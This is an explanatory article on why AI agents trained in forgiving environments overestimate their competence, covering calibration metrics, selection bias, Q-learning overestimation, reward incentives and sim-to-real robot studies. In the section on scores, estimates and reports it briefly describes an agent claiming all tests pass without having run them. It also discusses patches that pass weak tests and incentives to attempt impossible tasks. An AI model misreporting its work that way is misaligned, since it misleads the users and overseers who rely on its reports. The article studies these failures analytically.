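# Agents that overestimate their own competence after training in forgiving environments

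## What it means for an agent to overestimate its competence

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal by acting, observing the result and acting again. It overestimates its competence when it expects to succeed more often than it actually does. For example, in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.2-Codex write patches (changes to existing code) for 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software problems. They then had the same model review each patch and estimate the probability that it was correct. The average estimate was 73%, but only 35% of the patches passed the benchmark's tests.

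One suspected cause is training in environments that are easier than real ones. An agent trained where tools never break and every problem has an answer has had little chance to learn how often it fails elsewhere. This explanation is reasonable, but the 73% figure doesn't confirm it, because Kaddour and colleagues measured finished models and did not vary their training.

### Policies, rewards and environments

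Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a loop. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings and selects an action. The surroundings then move to a new state and return a number, the reward. For a robot arm learning to put cups on a shelf, the state might be the positions of the arm and cup, the action might be a small turn of the joints, and the reward might be 1 when the cup stands on the shelf and 0 otherwise. The rule that maps states to actions is called the policy, and is now usually a neural network. One complete attempt, successful or not, is called a rollout. Training runs many rollouts and adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

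The loop runs in a training environment. For the arm, this is often a physics simulator, where dropping a cup does no damage. For a coding agent, it is a copy of a software project, a description of what needs fixing, and a set of tests that determine the reward. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents in the same terms: the model is the policy, a call to an outside tool is the action, and the reward depends on whether the call was correct. The agent sees only the text that reaches it, never the whole state, which includes what the user really wants and whether each service is working.

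Deployment is the setting in which people put the trained agent to use. Often no reward arrives there, so nothing corrects a mistaken expectation.

### How an environment can be forgiving

A training environment is forgiving if an agent succeeds more easily in it than in deployment, so the label depends on where the agent will be deployed. The same simulator can be forgiving for a robot that will work in a kitchen but not for one that will work at a laboratory bench.

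Take physics. Suppose a simulated cup sticks to the gripper at any angle. A real cup is wet, and slips.

Tools can be too reliable during training. A booking agent might train with a calendar service that answers every request, then be deployed with one that times out on one request in twenty, though it has never had to retry. Zhou and colleagues collected real failures of this sort from bug reports for agent software, including a client program that by default waits indefinitely for a slow tool.

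Simulated users can be too cooperative. A simulated customer who wants a refund may give the correct order number as soon as the agent asks, while a real customer may give the number from last year's order and then decide she would rather have an exchange. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), from the developers of a language model, describes the usual training conditions as curated instructions and stable environments, and real conditions as unpredictable users and failing tools.

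An environment can also be forgiving because every task in it can be solved. A coding agent that trains only on faults somebody has already fixed never meets a request that it cannot fulfil. If a user later asks it to restore a file from a backup that never existed, it should say that the backup doesn't exist. Builders filter tasks this way because an automatic check needs something to check against. Even *Agent-Reflex* (2026), whose training method injects tool failures, keeps a task only if it has a verifiable solution or, where a tool has failed, a verifiable recovery. An agent can therefore train on tool failures without ever facing an impossible task.

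Last, graders can accept flawed work. If a function meant to sort any list is tested on only one list, a function that returns a memorized answer will pass. Some tests in real benchmarks are nearly as crude. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found a task about adding a cache whose tests passed even when the write function did nothing. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a project to strengthen such tests, treats passing them as necessary but not sufficient for a patch to be correct. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), its stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. If the new tests are right, about a fifth of those patches were wrong. Some of the new tests were themselves wrong at first, and the team had to revise or remove tests in 53 of 500 tasks because they required details peculiar to the reference solution.

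In the opening case, the tests were probably too strict and rejected some correct patches, which would make the 35% figure too low, though it is hard to say by how much. Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks, and in 141 of those the tests required something the instructions never mentioned. An earlier audit by OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If every one of those had rejected a correct patch, the true figure would be 65%, still short of 73%. But the true figure could be higher than 65%, because Dan and colleagues later repaired or discarded about two-thirds of the tasks.

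### Where to look for the estimate

Before anyone can call an agent's estimate too high, they have to find it. In a classical reinforcement learning agent the place to look is the value function, which gives the total reward the agent can expect from state $x$ onwards if it follows policy $\pi$:

$$V^{\pi}(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,r_{t+k}\;\middle|\;x_t=x\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. If the reward is 1 for final success and 0 for everything else, and $\gamma=1$, the sum is 1 in a successful rollout and 0 in a failed one, so its expected value is the probability of success. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) states this as a proposition for a robot whose attempts end either at a goal or in a failure. But an agent learns its value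 function from training rollouts, so the function estimates the probability of success in the training environment.

Some methods for training language models don't use a value function. GRPO, for example, compares each rollout with the average of a group of attempts at the same task. A researcher can ask an agent trained this way how confident it is, and the answer is called verbalized confidence. Hathidara (2026) used GRPO in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*. The prompt requires the agent to estimate the chance that the whole attempt will succeed, as a number from 0 to 100, after every action.

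A separate monitor can also estimate whether the agent will succeed, by reading the agent's transcript or the activity inside its network. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), monitors of internal activity predicted success better than methods based on the agent's output probabilities in all nine combinations of model and environment. This shows that the network contains information about coming failure, but not that the agent acts on it.

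The tasks an agent accepts may show what estimate of its competence it acts on. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. With success probability $p$, the expected profit is $p-(1-p)=2p-1$, so accepting makes sense only when $p$ exceeds one half. But a decision shows at most which side of a threshold the estimate falls on, and it also depends on the agent's attitude to risk. For example, after some experience of failure, Claude Sonnet 3.5 declined many more contracts while its stated probabilities fell only a little.

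Kaddour and colleagues write the quantity that all of these approximate as

$$P(\mathrm{IS}) := P(\mathrm{agent}_M \text{ succeeds on } t \mid \mathcal{I})$$

where $M$ is the underlying model, $t$ the task and $\mathcal{I}$ the information available at the time, which may be the task description alone, a half-finished attempt or a finished patch. IS stands for "I succeed". The notation descends from P(IK), the "probability that I know", which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, defined as the probability that a model will answer a given question correctly. They checked it by sampling many answers to the same question and counting the correct ones. Repeated rollouts do the same job for an agent.

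P(IS) concerns the whole rollout, and multiplying the confidences for the separate steps does not recover it. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show why in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. In their example, an attempt has two steps, and both succeed if a single coin flip lands heads. Each step has a 1/2 probability of success, so the product is 1/4, but the attempt succeeds half the time. If the second step succeeds on tails instead, the product is still 1/4, but the attempt never succeeds.

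The formula also has no symbol for the environment, which matters here because the same model, with the same task and information, might succeed nine times in ten with a dependable tool and five times in ten with a flaky one. If it is trained with the dependable tool and deployed with the flaky one, an estimate of 90% is accurate for training and 40 points too high for deployment. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by defining competence as always relative to a task, a context and a standard that an evaluator sets.

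### Ten tasks, three agents

Three hypothetical agents with equal skill attempt the same ten tasks. All three solve the same four and fail the other six, and they differ only in their stated probabilities of success.

| Task | Outcome | Overconfident agent | Base-rate agent | Informed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | solved | 90% | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | solved | 90% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | solved | 90% | 40% | 60% |
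| 4 | failed | 90% | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | failed | 90% | 40% | 60% |
| 6 | solved | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| 7 | failed | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| 8 | failed | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| 9 | failed | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| 10 | failed | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| **Mean estimate** | 40% solved | 75% | 40% | 40% |
| **Overconfidence** | | 35 points | 0 | 0 |
| **ECE** | | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.325 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
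| **AUROC** | | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Overconfidence is the mean estimate minus the actual success rate, here 75% minus 40%. It depends on the tasks as much as on the agent. Newer agents solve up to 99.4% of the repaired SWE-bench Pro tasks, and an agent that did so after estimating 73% would have greatly underestimated itself. Agents still overestimate themselves on harder tasks. *Blind Spots* (2026), a study of command-line work, reports that every model in its self-prediction test overestimated its success rate, by 13 to 41 percentage points.

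An agent is calibrated if it solves a fraction $p$ of the tasks to which it gives probability $p$. The overconfident agent gives 90% to five tasks and solves three (60%), then gives 60% to five tasks and solves one (20%). Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the estimates into bins and averages the gaps between estimated and actual success rates, weighting each bin by its number of tasks: $0.5\times|0.9-0.6|+0.5\times|0.6-0.2|=0.35$. This equals the agent's overconfidence only because its estimates are too high in both bins. If the informed agent swapped its numbers, giving 20% to the first five tasks and 60% to the rest, its mean would still be 40% and its overconfidence zero, but its ECE would be 0.40. But ECE also depends on the chosen number and width of the bins, and Lin and colleagues note that this choice can change which method scores best.

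The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean of $(c-Y)^2$, where $c$ is the stated probability and $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower is better. An agent that said 50% every time would score 0.25, which beats the overconfident agent's 0.325. If the true probability is $p$, the expected score for stating $c$ is

$$p(1-p)+(c-p)^2$$

and that is smallest at $c=p$. An agent can't improve its expected score by shading its estimate up or down, which is what makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule and a natural choice of training reward.

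AUROC depends only on the order of the numbers, not their size. Pairing each of the four successes with each of the six failures gives 24 pairs. The overconfident agent gave the success a higher number than the failure in 12 pairs, the same number in 10 and a lower number in 2. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71. The informed agent has the same AUROC because its numbers put the tasks in the same order.

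The base-rate agent is perfectly calibrated because it gives every task a 40% chance of success, and 40% of its tasks succeed. But all 24 of its pairs are ties, so its estimates don't help someone decide which three tasks to hand to a human. It still gets a better Brier score than the overconfident agent, which can partly tell which tasks are hard. A decomposition that Lin and colleagues trace to Murphy in 1973 explains the overconfident agent's score of 0.325 as 0.24 that any forecaster faces at this base rate, plus 0.125 for miscalibration, minus 0.04 for separating easier tasks from harder ones. A training method that only lowered every estimate could remove most of the 0.125 without teaching the agent anything about individual tasks.

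### Score, estimate and report

Suppose a coding agent solves 90% of its tasks in a training environment with dependable tools and 50% at work. The 90% is an inflated score, which is a fact about the test and misleads the developers. If the agent, when asked beforehand, gives itself an 85% chance of solving a task at work, it has made an inflated estimate. If it writes after a job that all tests pass, when its log shows that it never ran them, it has made a false report, also called overclaiming.

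Each of these can occur without the others. A walking robot can score well in a simulator and do much worse outdoors without having any estimate of its own success. An agent can correctly estimate its chance of success at 50% and still report work it never did. An agent that declares a patch correct because it passed a weak set of tests has made an error of judgement, even though its account of what it did matches its log.

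*Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) reports that much of the gain from standard reinforcement learning in clean settings disappears once tools and users become noisy. This is evidence of inflated scores, since the paper compares success rates and involves no predictions by the agents. The 73% from Kaddour and colleagues is evidence of an inflated estimate, but its cause is unknown. To link inflated estimates to forgiving training, an experimenter would have to train copies of one model in a forgiving and a strict version of the same environment, then ask both for estimates on the same deployment tasks. The experimenter would need to report each copy's estimate and success rate, not just the gap between them, because strict training may narrow the gap by making the agent better at the work rather than by lowering its estimate.

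## Theoretical reasons why training makes estimates of competence too high

There are several theoretical reasons why training might inflate an agent's estimate of its competence. A person or algorithm picks the best of several noisy estimates. The agent learns to expect a higher success rate than it will have in deployment. It gets no reward for declining a hopeless task or for stating an accurate probability. And its estimate may change too little with the difficulty of the task. Picking the best of noisy estimates and failing to reward caution would be problems even in a perfectly realistic training environment. The argument about success rates depends on the environment being forgiving, and the argument about difficulty partly does.

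### Choosing the best of several noisy scores

Suppose a team trains two walking policies and keeps the one that scores higher in a simulator. Both policies are equally good in reality, with a true value of 0. The simulator overrates or underrates each policy by 1, with equal probability and independently, so each score is right on average. The higher score is −1 only when both errors are negative, which happens a quarter of the time. Its expected value is therefore

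$$\tfrac{3}{4}(1)+\tfrac{1}{4}(-1)=0.5$$

With ten such policies, the best score has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being −1, and its expected value is about 0.998. The score is high because the team kept a policy that had been lucky, not because it measured any policy badly.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer’s curse*, showed that this holds for decisions in general: anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the version for robots and called it simulation optimization bias. Let $\xi$ stand for the physical properties of one simulated world, such as masses and friction, and let $J(\theta,\xi)$ be the expected total reward in that world of a policy with parameters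 $\theta$. What the developers want to know is the average over all the worlds the robot might meet, $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_\xi[J(\theta,\xi)]$. What they can compute is an average over $n$ sampled worlds:

$$\hat J_n(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(\theta,\xi_i)$$

For a policy fixed in advance, this average is unbiased, so $\mathbb{E}[\hat J_n(\theta)]=J(\theta)$. But in every sample the best score is at least as high as the score of any particular policy. Taking expectations on both sides gives $\mathbb{E}[\max_{\theta'}\hat J_n(\theta')]\ge J(\theta)$. That is true of every policy, including the one that is really best, so

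$$b=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\theta}\hat J_n(\theta)\Big]-\max_{\theta}J(\theta)\;\ge\;0$$

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which states that the expected value of a convex function, here the maximum, is at least the function of the expected values. The bias is zero if the same policy scores highest in every sample. Otherwise the team usually makes a second mistake too, because the policy it picks may be worse than the best one available. It then overrates the chosen policy by more than $b$.

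Muratore and colleagues illustrate this with a catapult passenger who is on either Mars or Venus, doesn't know which, and adjusts the spring to fly as low as possible. A setting tuned on 30 simulated launches suits the mix of planets that happened to come up in them. They calculate that the real flight would go about 0.9 metres higher than simulated. Using more simulated worlds reduces the bias. In the example with two policies, averaging each score over two independent simulators instead of one lowers the expected best score from 0.5 to 0.375.

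The derivation assumes that the real world comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones, so it describes a simulator that is inaccurate but not lenient. Leniency adds a separate error. If the simulator also scored every policy 0.2 too high, the expected best of two scores would be 0.7. Retesting the winner in newly sampled worlds would remove the 0.5 that came from luck, but the 0.2 would remain as long as the new worlds were lenient too. If the simulator always misjudged both policies by the same amount, choosing between them would add no further bias. Versions of one policy from successive days of training are likely to share errors, so picking the best of ten such versions probably inflates the best score much less than picking the best of ten unrelated policies would.

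Trials on real robots can measure the resulting gap, which is an inflated score and not an inflated estimate.

### The same error inside the agent

Some agents make this kind of choice internally, at every step of training. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learns a function $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each action it receives a reward $R$, arrives in a new state $S'$, and moves its old estimate towards the target

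$$Y=R+\gamma\max_{a}Q(S',a)$$

The algorithm takes the maximum over estimates that have errors. If the new state has two actions, both worth 0, and the estimates are off by plus or minus 1 as before, the target is too high by $0.5\gamma$ on average. The algorithm then uses the inflated estimate to compute the target for the previous state, so the error spreads backwards.

van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved that this doesn't depend on where the errors come from. Take a state with $m$ actions, all with the same true value $V$. Suppose the errors in the estimates add up to exactly zero but have a mean square $C$ greater than zero. Then

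$$\max_a Q(s,a)\ge V+\sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}$$

If the errors cancel out but are not all zero, at least one is positive, and taking the maximum selects a positive error. With four actions and a mean squared error of 1, the highest estimate is at least 0.58 too high. This minimum occurs when three estimates are 0.58 too high and the fourth is 1.73 too low. The typical overestimate is larger and grows with the number of actions. If the errors are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the expected overestimate for $m$ actions is $(m-1)/(m+1)$, which is 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten.

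The effect is also large in practice. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a deep neural network, on Atari games and compared its value estimates with the reward that the finished policy actually collected. The estimates were consistently too high, in some games vastly so, and in two extreme cases the agent's scores fell when the overestimation began. The agent trained and played in the same games, so a forgiving environment can't explain the result.

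The error doesn't always lower the agent's scores. If every value were too high by the same amount, the agent would still rank its actions correctly and play just as well, but anyone who read its value function as an estimate of competence would overestimate how well it plays.

Double Q-learning reduces the bias by keeping two sets of estimates, each learned from different experience. One set selects the action and the other estimates its value. A lucky error in the first set doesn't make a lucky error in the second more likely, so in the example with two worthless actions the expected estimate drops from 0.5 to 0. The method can also underestimate. Suppose one action is worth 1 and the other 0, again with errors of plus or minus 1. Ordinary Q-learning estimates the state's value at 1.25 on average and Double Q-learning at 0.75, while the best action is worth 1. But an agent that chose by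 the first set would pick the worse action a quarter of the time and earn 0.75 on average, so Double Q-learning's estimate is accurate for that agent.

For Atari, van Hasselt and colleagues used an older copy of the network as the second set of estimates. The two copies share some errors, so this only partly separates selecting actions from evaluating them, but it still brought the estimates much closer to the true values and raised scores in several games. Overestimation also affects actor-critic methods, which train a policy and a value estimate side by side (Korkmaz, 2024, *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

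An agent that can act has some protection against overestimation because, as *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) explains, it will choose an overrated action more often, see what happens and correct the estimate. The Atari results show that this protection is incomplete, since DQN still overestimated values even though it could try any action. An agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded data doesn't have this protection. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the maximum can then select an action that nobody took in that state in the recordings. The network has to guess the value of such an action. If the guess is too high, no later experience corrects it, and the error spreads to other states as before.

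Many methods that learn from fixed data therefore make the estimates deliberately pessimistic. In *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) train two value functions, average their estimates, and subtract a multiple of the gap between them. With the multiple they used in their tests, the result is the lower of the two estimates, so 0.9 and 0.5 become 0.5. They then steer learning towards actions for which this pessimistic estimate is high.

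### A success rate learned in training

Here the forgiving environment matters. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of its training tasks, and has learned that a certain warning, such as an unexpected error message early in a job, is a bad sign. In the form of odds, its success rate is 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the odds after the warning:

$$\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{warning})}{P(\text{failure}\mid\text{warning})}=\frac{P(\text{success})}{P(\text{failure})}\times\frac{P(\text{warning}\mid\text{success})}{P(\text{warning}\mid\text{failure})}$$

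If the warning appears half as often in successful rollouts as in failed ones, it halves the odds of success to 2 to 1, so the agent should estimate a 67% chance of success. If the agent succeeds only 30% of the time in deployment, and the warning is just as informative there, the odds fall from 3 to 7 to 3 to 14, and the right estimate is 18%. An agent that carries over its training success rate will still estimate 67%.

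For example, suppose the warning appears in 30% of successes and 60% of failures, and each setting has 100 tasks.

| | Training | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Successes with the warning | 24 | 9 |
| Failures with the warning | 12 | 42 |
| **Success rate with the warning** | 67% | 18% |
| Successes without the warning | 56 | 21 |
| Failures without the warning | 8 | 28 |
| **Success rate without the warning** | 88% | 43% |

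The agent learns the two percentages in the training column, which are perfectly calibrated in training. In deployment it sees the warning 51 times instead of 36, so its average estimate falls from 80% to 77%. But its success rate falls by 50 points, which leaves its average estimate 47 points too high even though it reads every warning correctly.

A test of discrimination would not detect this overestimate. The AUROC is 0.65 in both columns because the warning separates successes from failures equally well. A developer who knew both success rates could correct the estimates by multiplying all the agent's odds by the same factor, here about 0.11. But the developer usually doesn't know the success rate in deployment and hoped to learn it from the agent.

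The calculation assumes that the agent has learned its success rate in training, that it doesn't notice that the setting has changed, and that the warning keeps its meaning. The last assumption is often generous. If tools never failed in training, the agent has never seen a timeout there, so it can't learn from its own experience how much a timeout should lower its odds. On the other hand, an agent that notices unfamiliar surroundings might lower its estimate, in which case the 67% is too pessimistic a guess about how it would behave.

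Experiments with factual questions suggest that confidence estimates calibrated on one set of questions can be too high on another. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate component to estimate whether answers from the language model Qwen3-14B were correct, and calibrated it on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. The system showed an answer only if its estimated probability of being correct exceeded a threshold. On new TriviaQA questions, the system beat a filter based on the original model's own judgement of its answers. On a different collection, NQ-Open, it scored worse than a system that never answers. Under the paper's scoring rule, this can happen only if, at some threshold, the proportion of shown answers that were correct was below the threshold, even though the system's estimate for each of them was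 above it.

Moon (2026) found something similar in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* when applying a calibration from TriviaQA to PopQA, another set of factual questions. At a threshold of 75%, the calibrated filter did worse than telling the models that they could reply "I abstain". Neither experiment isolates the success rate as the cause. The models' self-assessments may have become less informative on the new questions, and Terven and colleagues graded by exact match, which rejects some correct answers. Both experiments also tested calibrations fitted after training, rather than expectations that an agent had formed by acting in a forgiving environment.

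### Failing and declining pay the same

Many training setups give a reward of 1 when an automatic check passes and 0 otherwise. An agent that attempts a task with success probability $p$ has an expected reward of $p$, while an agent that declines gets 0. Attempting therefore has a higher expected reward than declining whenever $p>0$, and the same expected reward when $p=0$.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove the corresponding result for tests. If a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", then "I don't know" is never the best reply, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting ignorance, including SWE-bench, an earlier set of software problems of the same kind as SWE-bench Pro. Lax software tests strengthen the incentive to guess,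 because a coding agent with no chance of fixing a fault may still have some chance of writing a patch that passes, which makes even an impossible task worth attempting.

A penalty for failure changes the calculation. If success pays 1, failure costs $c$ and declining pays 0, the expected reward for attempting is

$$p-c(1-p)$$

and this is positive only when

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of 1 for failure, as in the contracts that Barkan and colleagues offered, the agent should attempt only tasks at which it has more than a 50% chance of success. A penalty of 3 raises this threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. Developers can get the same thresholds without penalties by rewarding the agent for declining. If failure earns 0 and declining earns 0.75, the threshold is again 75%. A small deduction for every attempt helps only slightly. If success earns 1 and every attempt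 loses 0.02, the threshold is only 2%.

This matters when mistakes go unpenalized in training but do harm in deployment. If a task has a 40% chance of success and a success is worth 1, attempting it has an expected value of 0.4 when failure carries no penalty. In a job where a failure does three times as much harm as a success does good, the same attempt has an expected value of $0.4-3(0.6)=-1.4$. The agent may know that its chance is 40% and still attempt the task, because training never gave it a reason to act on that knowledge.

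GRPO compares each rollout's reward with the average for its group, so an agent learns nothing from a hopeless task if failing and declining get the same reward. Suppose the agent fails in seven of eight rollouts and declines in the eighth. Without a penalty for failure, every rollout gets 0, which equals the average, so training changes nothing. If failure gets −1 and declining still gets 0, the average is −7/8 and declining beats it, so training makes declining more likely. This works only if the agent occasionally declines, because training can't reinforce something the agent never does.

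If a reward has no penalty for failure, attempting a task is always worthwhile, even when training tasks are exactly as hard as real ones. This is different from a forgiving environment, where success is easier than in deployment.

Stated confidence doesn't affect such a reward either. Suppose two copies of an agent do identical work, but one writes "95% sure" before every task and the other writes "40% sure". They get the same reward, so the reward gives no reason to correct either number and no direct reason to raise it. Confidence might still rise as a side effect, because training makes everything in a successful rollout more likely, including confident phrases. Only measurement can show whether this happens. The incentives differ when people do the grading, because they may like a confident tone, and when the reward is based on a proper scoring rule, which rewards accurate probabilities.

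An observer also can't infer how likely an agent thinks it is to succeed from the fact that it makes an attempt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, put 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025 and told them in the prompt how errors and abstentions would be scored. The models abstained more often as the penalty for errors rose. But at scores equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored lower than they would have by never answering. They may have overestimated their chances of being right, or estimated them well and not applied the scoring rule.

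Moon tried to separate these possibilities in small open models, using 12 versions from different stages of training. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% had almost no effect (abstention fell by 0.8 points). In a more telling test, Moon showed each model one of its own answers, stated the chance that it was correct, gave the threshold and asked whether to submit the answer. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037. Their behaviour depended far more on how the prompt offered abstention than on any comparison of probabilities, so their decisions to answer are very weak evidence of how likely they thought success was. The finding may not carry over to stronger agents,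 since these models have 3 to 8 billion parameters and the leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the stakes.

### Estimates that respond too weakly to difficulty

An agent can be right on average in training and still be wrong in a predictable way about particular tasks. Let $\bar p$ be its average chance of success in training and $p$ its chance at one task. Suppose its estimate moves in the right direction when tasks get harder, but only by a fraction $k$ of the true change:

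$$e=\bar p+k(p-\bar p),\qquad e-p=(1-k)(\bar p-p)$$

The overconfidence, $e-p$, is zero for a task of average difficulty, negative for an easier task and positive for a harder one. For example, if $k=0.5$, an agent might train on tasks that are half easy, with a 95% chance of success, and half harder, with a 65% chance. It estimates 87.5% for the easy tasks and 72.5% for the harder ones, so the errors cancel and its mean estimate of 80% is correct. On deployment tasks where its chance of success is 30%, it estimates 55%, which is 25 points too high.

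Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described it in people in 1977. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested for it in 11 language models released in 2024 and 2025. In one test, a model guesses the age at which a person will die, given the person's sex and present age, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the true probabilities. Changing the margin of error varies the difficulty while the rest of the question stays the same. When a guess had to be within one year, the models' average stated probability was 34.2% and the true figure was 9.6%. For 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%.

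Between those two points the true probability rises by 82 points and the stated one by 46, so $k$ is about 0.56. Models vary widely around this average. The regression of overconfidence on difficulty had a slope of 0.17 for models marketed as reasoning models and 0.73 for the others, where 0 would mean no hard-easy effect. For Claude Haiku 3 the slope was almost exactly 1, meaning that its confidence hardly changed as the questions got harder. The low slope for reasoning models shows that a model's confidence need not respond weakly to difficulty.

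Michael and colleagues attribute the effect to noise, because difficulty changes accuracy directly while confidence is only an imperfect signal of accuracy. Even a perfectly calibrated agent can therefore show the effect. For example, if the first five tasks in the table of ten are the easier ones, the base-rate agent's constant estimate of 40% is 20 points too low on those and 20 points too high on the harder five. Its estimates are still the best it can make if it can't tell the tasks apart. They become a problem only when somebody deploys it on tasks like the harder five.

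This argument depends only partly on a forgiving environment. If an agent's estimates of its competence respond too weakly to difficulty, they will be wrong on hard tasks whatever environment it trained in. But the agent will be overconfident on average only if the tasks it meets in deployment are harder than those on which its estimates were accurate. By the same formula, an agent that trained on harder tasks than it meets in deployment should underestimate itself.

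This argument overlaps with the one about success rates, so adding their effects together would count some of the same effect twice. The agent with the warning message lowered its average estimate by 3 points when its success rate fell by 50. This very weak response to difficulty, with a $k$ of about 0.06, arose only because the agent carried over an old success rate and had a single, rather uninformative cue to correct it with.

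### From an estimate to a stated probability

These arguments don't prove that an agent will give a high number when asked how likely it is to succeed. A language model writes its answer the same way it writes everything else, and the number needn't come from any of the quantities the arguments describe.

Selection inflates the score of the version developers release, but the model has no access to that score unless somebody includes it in the prompt or the training data. GRPO doesn't train a Q-function, so there are no Q-values to inflate. The calculation with the warning message assumes that the agent has learned how often it succeeded in training. Training adjusts the model's weights after each group of rollouts but doesn't give it a count of its successes. The model might learn its success rate anyway, but its estimates might also come from what people have written about the abilities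 of AI systems, or be the same for every task, such as 70%.

The argument from difficulty has a similar gap, because a weak response to difficulty doesn't determine the agent's average estimate in training. If the agent with $k=0.5$ states 50% on average in training but succeeds at 80% of its tasks, it will state 25% on tasks with a 30% chance of success, and so will be slightly underconfident. A reward that ignores stated confidence would correct neither underconfidence nor overconfidence.

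An agent's stated confidence may also differ from the estimate it acts on. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) told each model the penalty for a wrong answer and asked it to state its confidence and either answer or abstain. According to Moon's summary, the models abstained about equally often whatever the penalty, and would have scored better by abstaining whenever their stated confidence fell below the right threshold. At least in that setting, stated confidence contained useful information that the models didn't use when deciding whether to answer.

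The arguments lead to different predictions for the experiment that trains one copy of a model in a forgiving environment and another in a strict one. Giving no reward for declining would affect both copies, so it can't explain a difference between them. If agents carry their training success rate over into their estimates in deployment, the copies' estimates should differ even when the copies are equally skilled. With the numbers from the warning example, a copy that succeeded 80% of the time in training would estimate 77% on average in deployment, and a copy whose training success rate matched the deployment rate would estimate 30%. If both copies stated 77%, they would be equally overconfident, and the forgiving environment would not be the reason.

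## Robots whose simulator scores did not hold in the real world

Robotics provides the most direct measurements of how much a forgiving environment inflates a score, because researchers can run the same policy in a simulator and on a real robot. These studies did not measure the robots' own estimates of their chances of success, so the results are evidence that simulator scores misled designers, but not that the robots overestimated themselves.

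### Sliding along walls

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2020) compares robots' real-world scores with their scores in Habitat, a simulator in which virtual robots move through 3D scans of real buildings. The robot was given the distance and direction of a point and had to reach it. At each step it could turn 30 degrees, move 25 centimetres forward or stop, and it succeeded if it stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal.

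The team put cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room, in an easy, a medium and a hard arrangement. They scanned each arrangement with a 3D camera and loaded the scans into the Habitat simulator. They tested nine navigation models, which had trained in 72 other scanned environments and differed in their sensors and training settings. In each arrangement, each model made five trips three times each, with the same starting points and goals in the simulator as in reality. The 405 runs on a real wheeled robot took about 40 hours, and the 405 in the simulator took less than a minute.

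To compare the results, they introduced the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient (SRCC). If $s_i$ is model $i$'s score in the simulator, $r_i$ is its score on the real robot, and $\bar s$ and $\bar r$ are the averages over all models, then

$$\mathrm{SRCC}=\frac{\sum_i(s_i-\bar s)(r_i-\bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(s_i-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)^2}}$$

This is the ordinary Pearson correlation. It is 1 if the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones, and 0 if there is no linear relation between them.

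With the simulator settings of a 2019 navigation competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates (the SRCC) was 0.18. Eight of the nine models succeeded on almost every simulated run, but real success rates varied widely, so a team could not have chosen the best model for a robot from simulator results alone.

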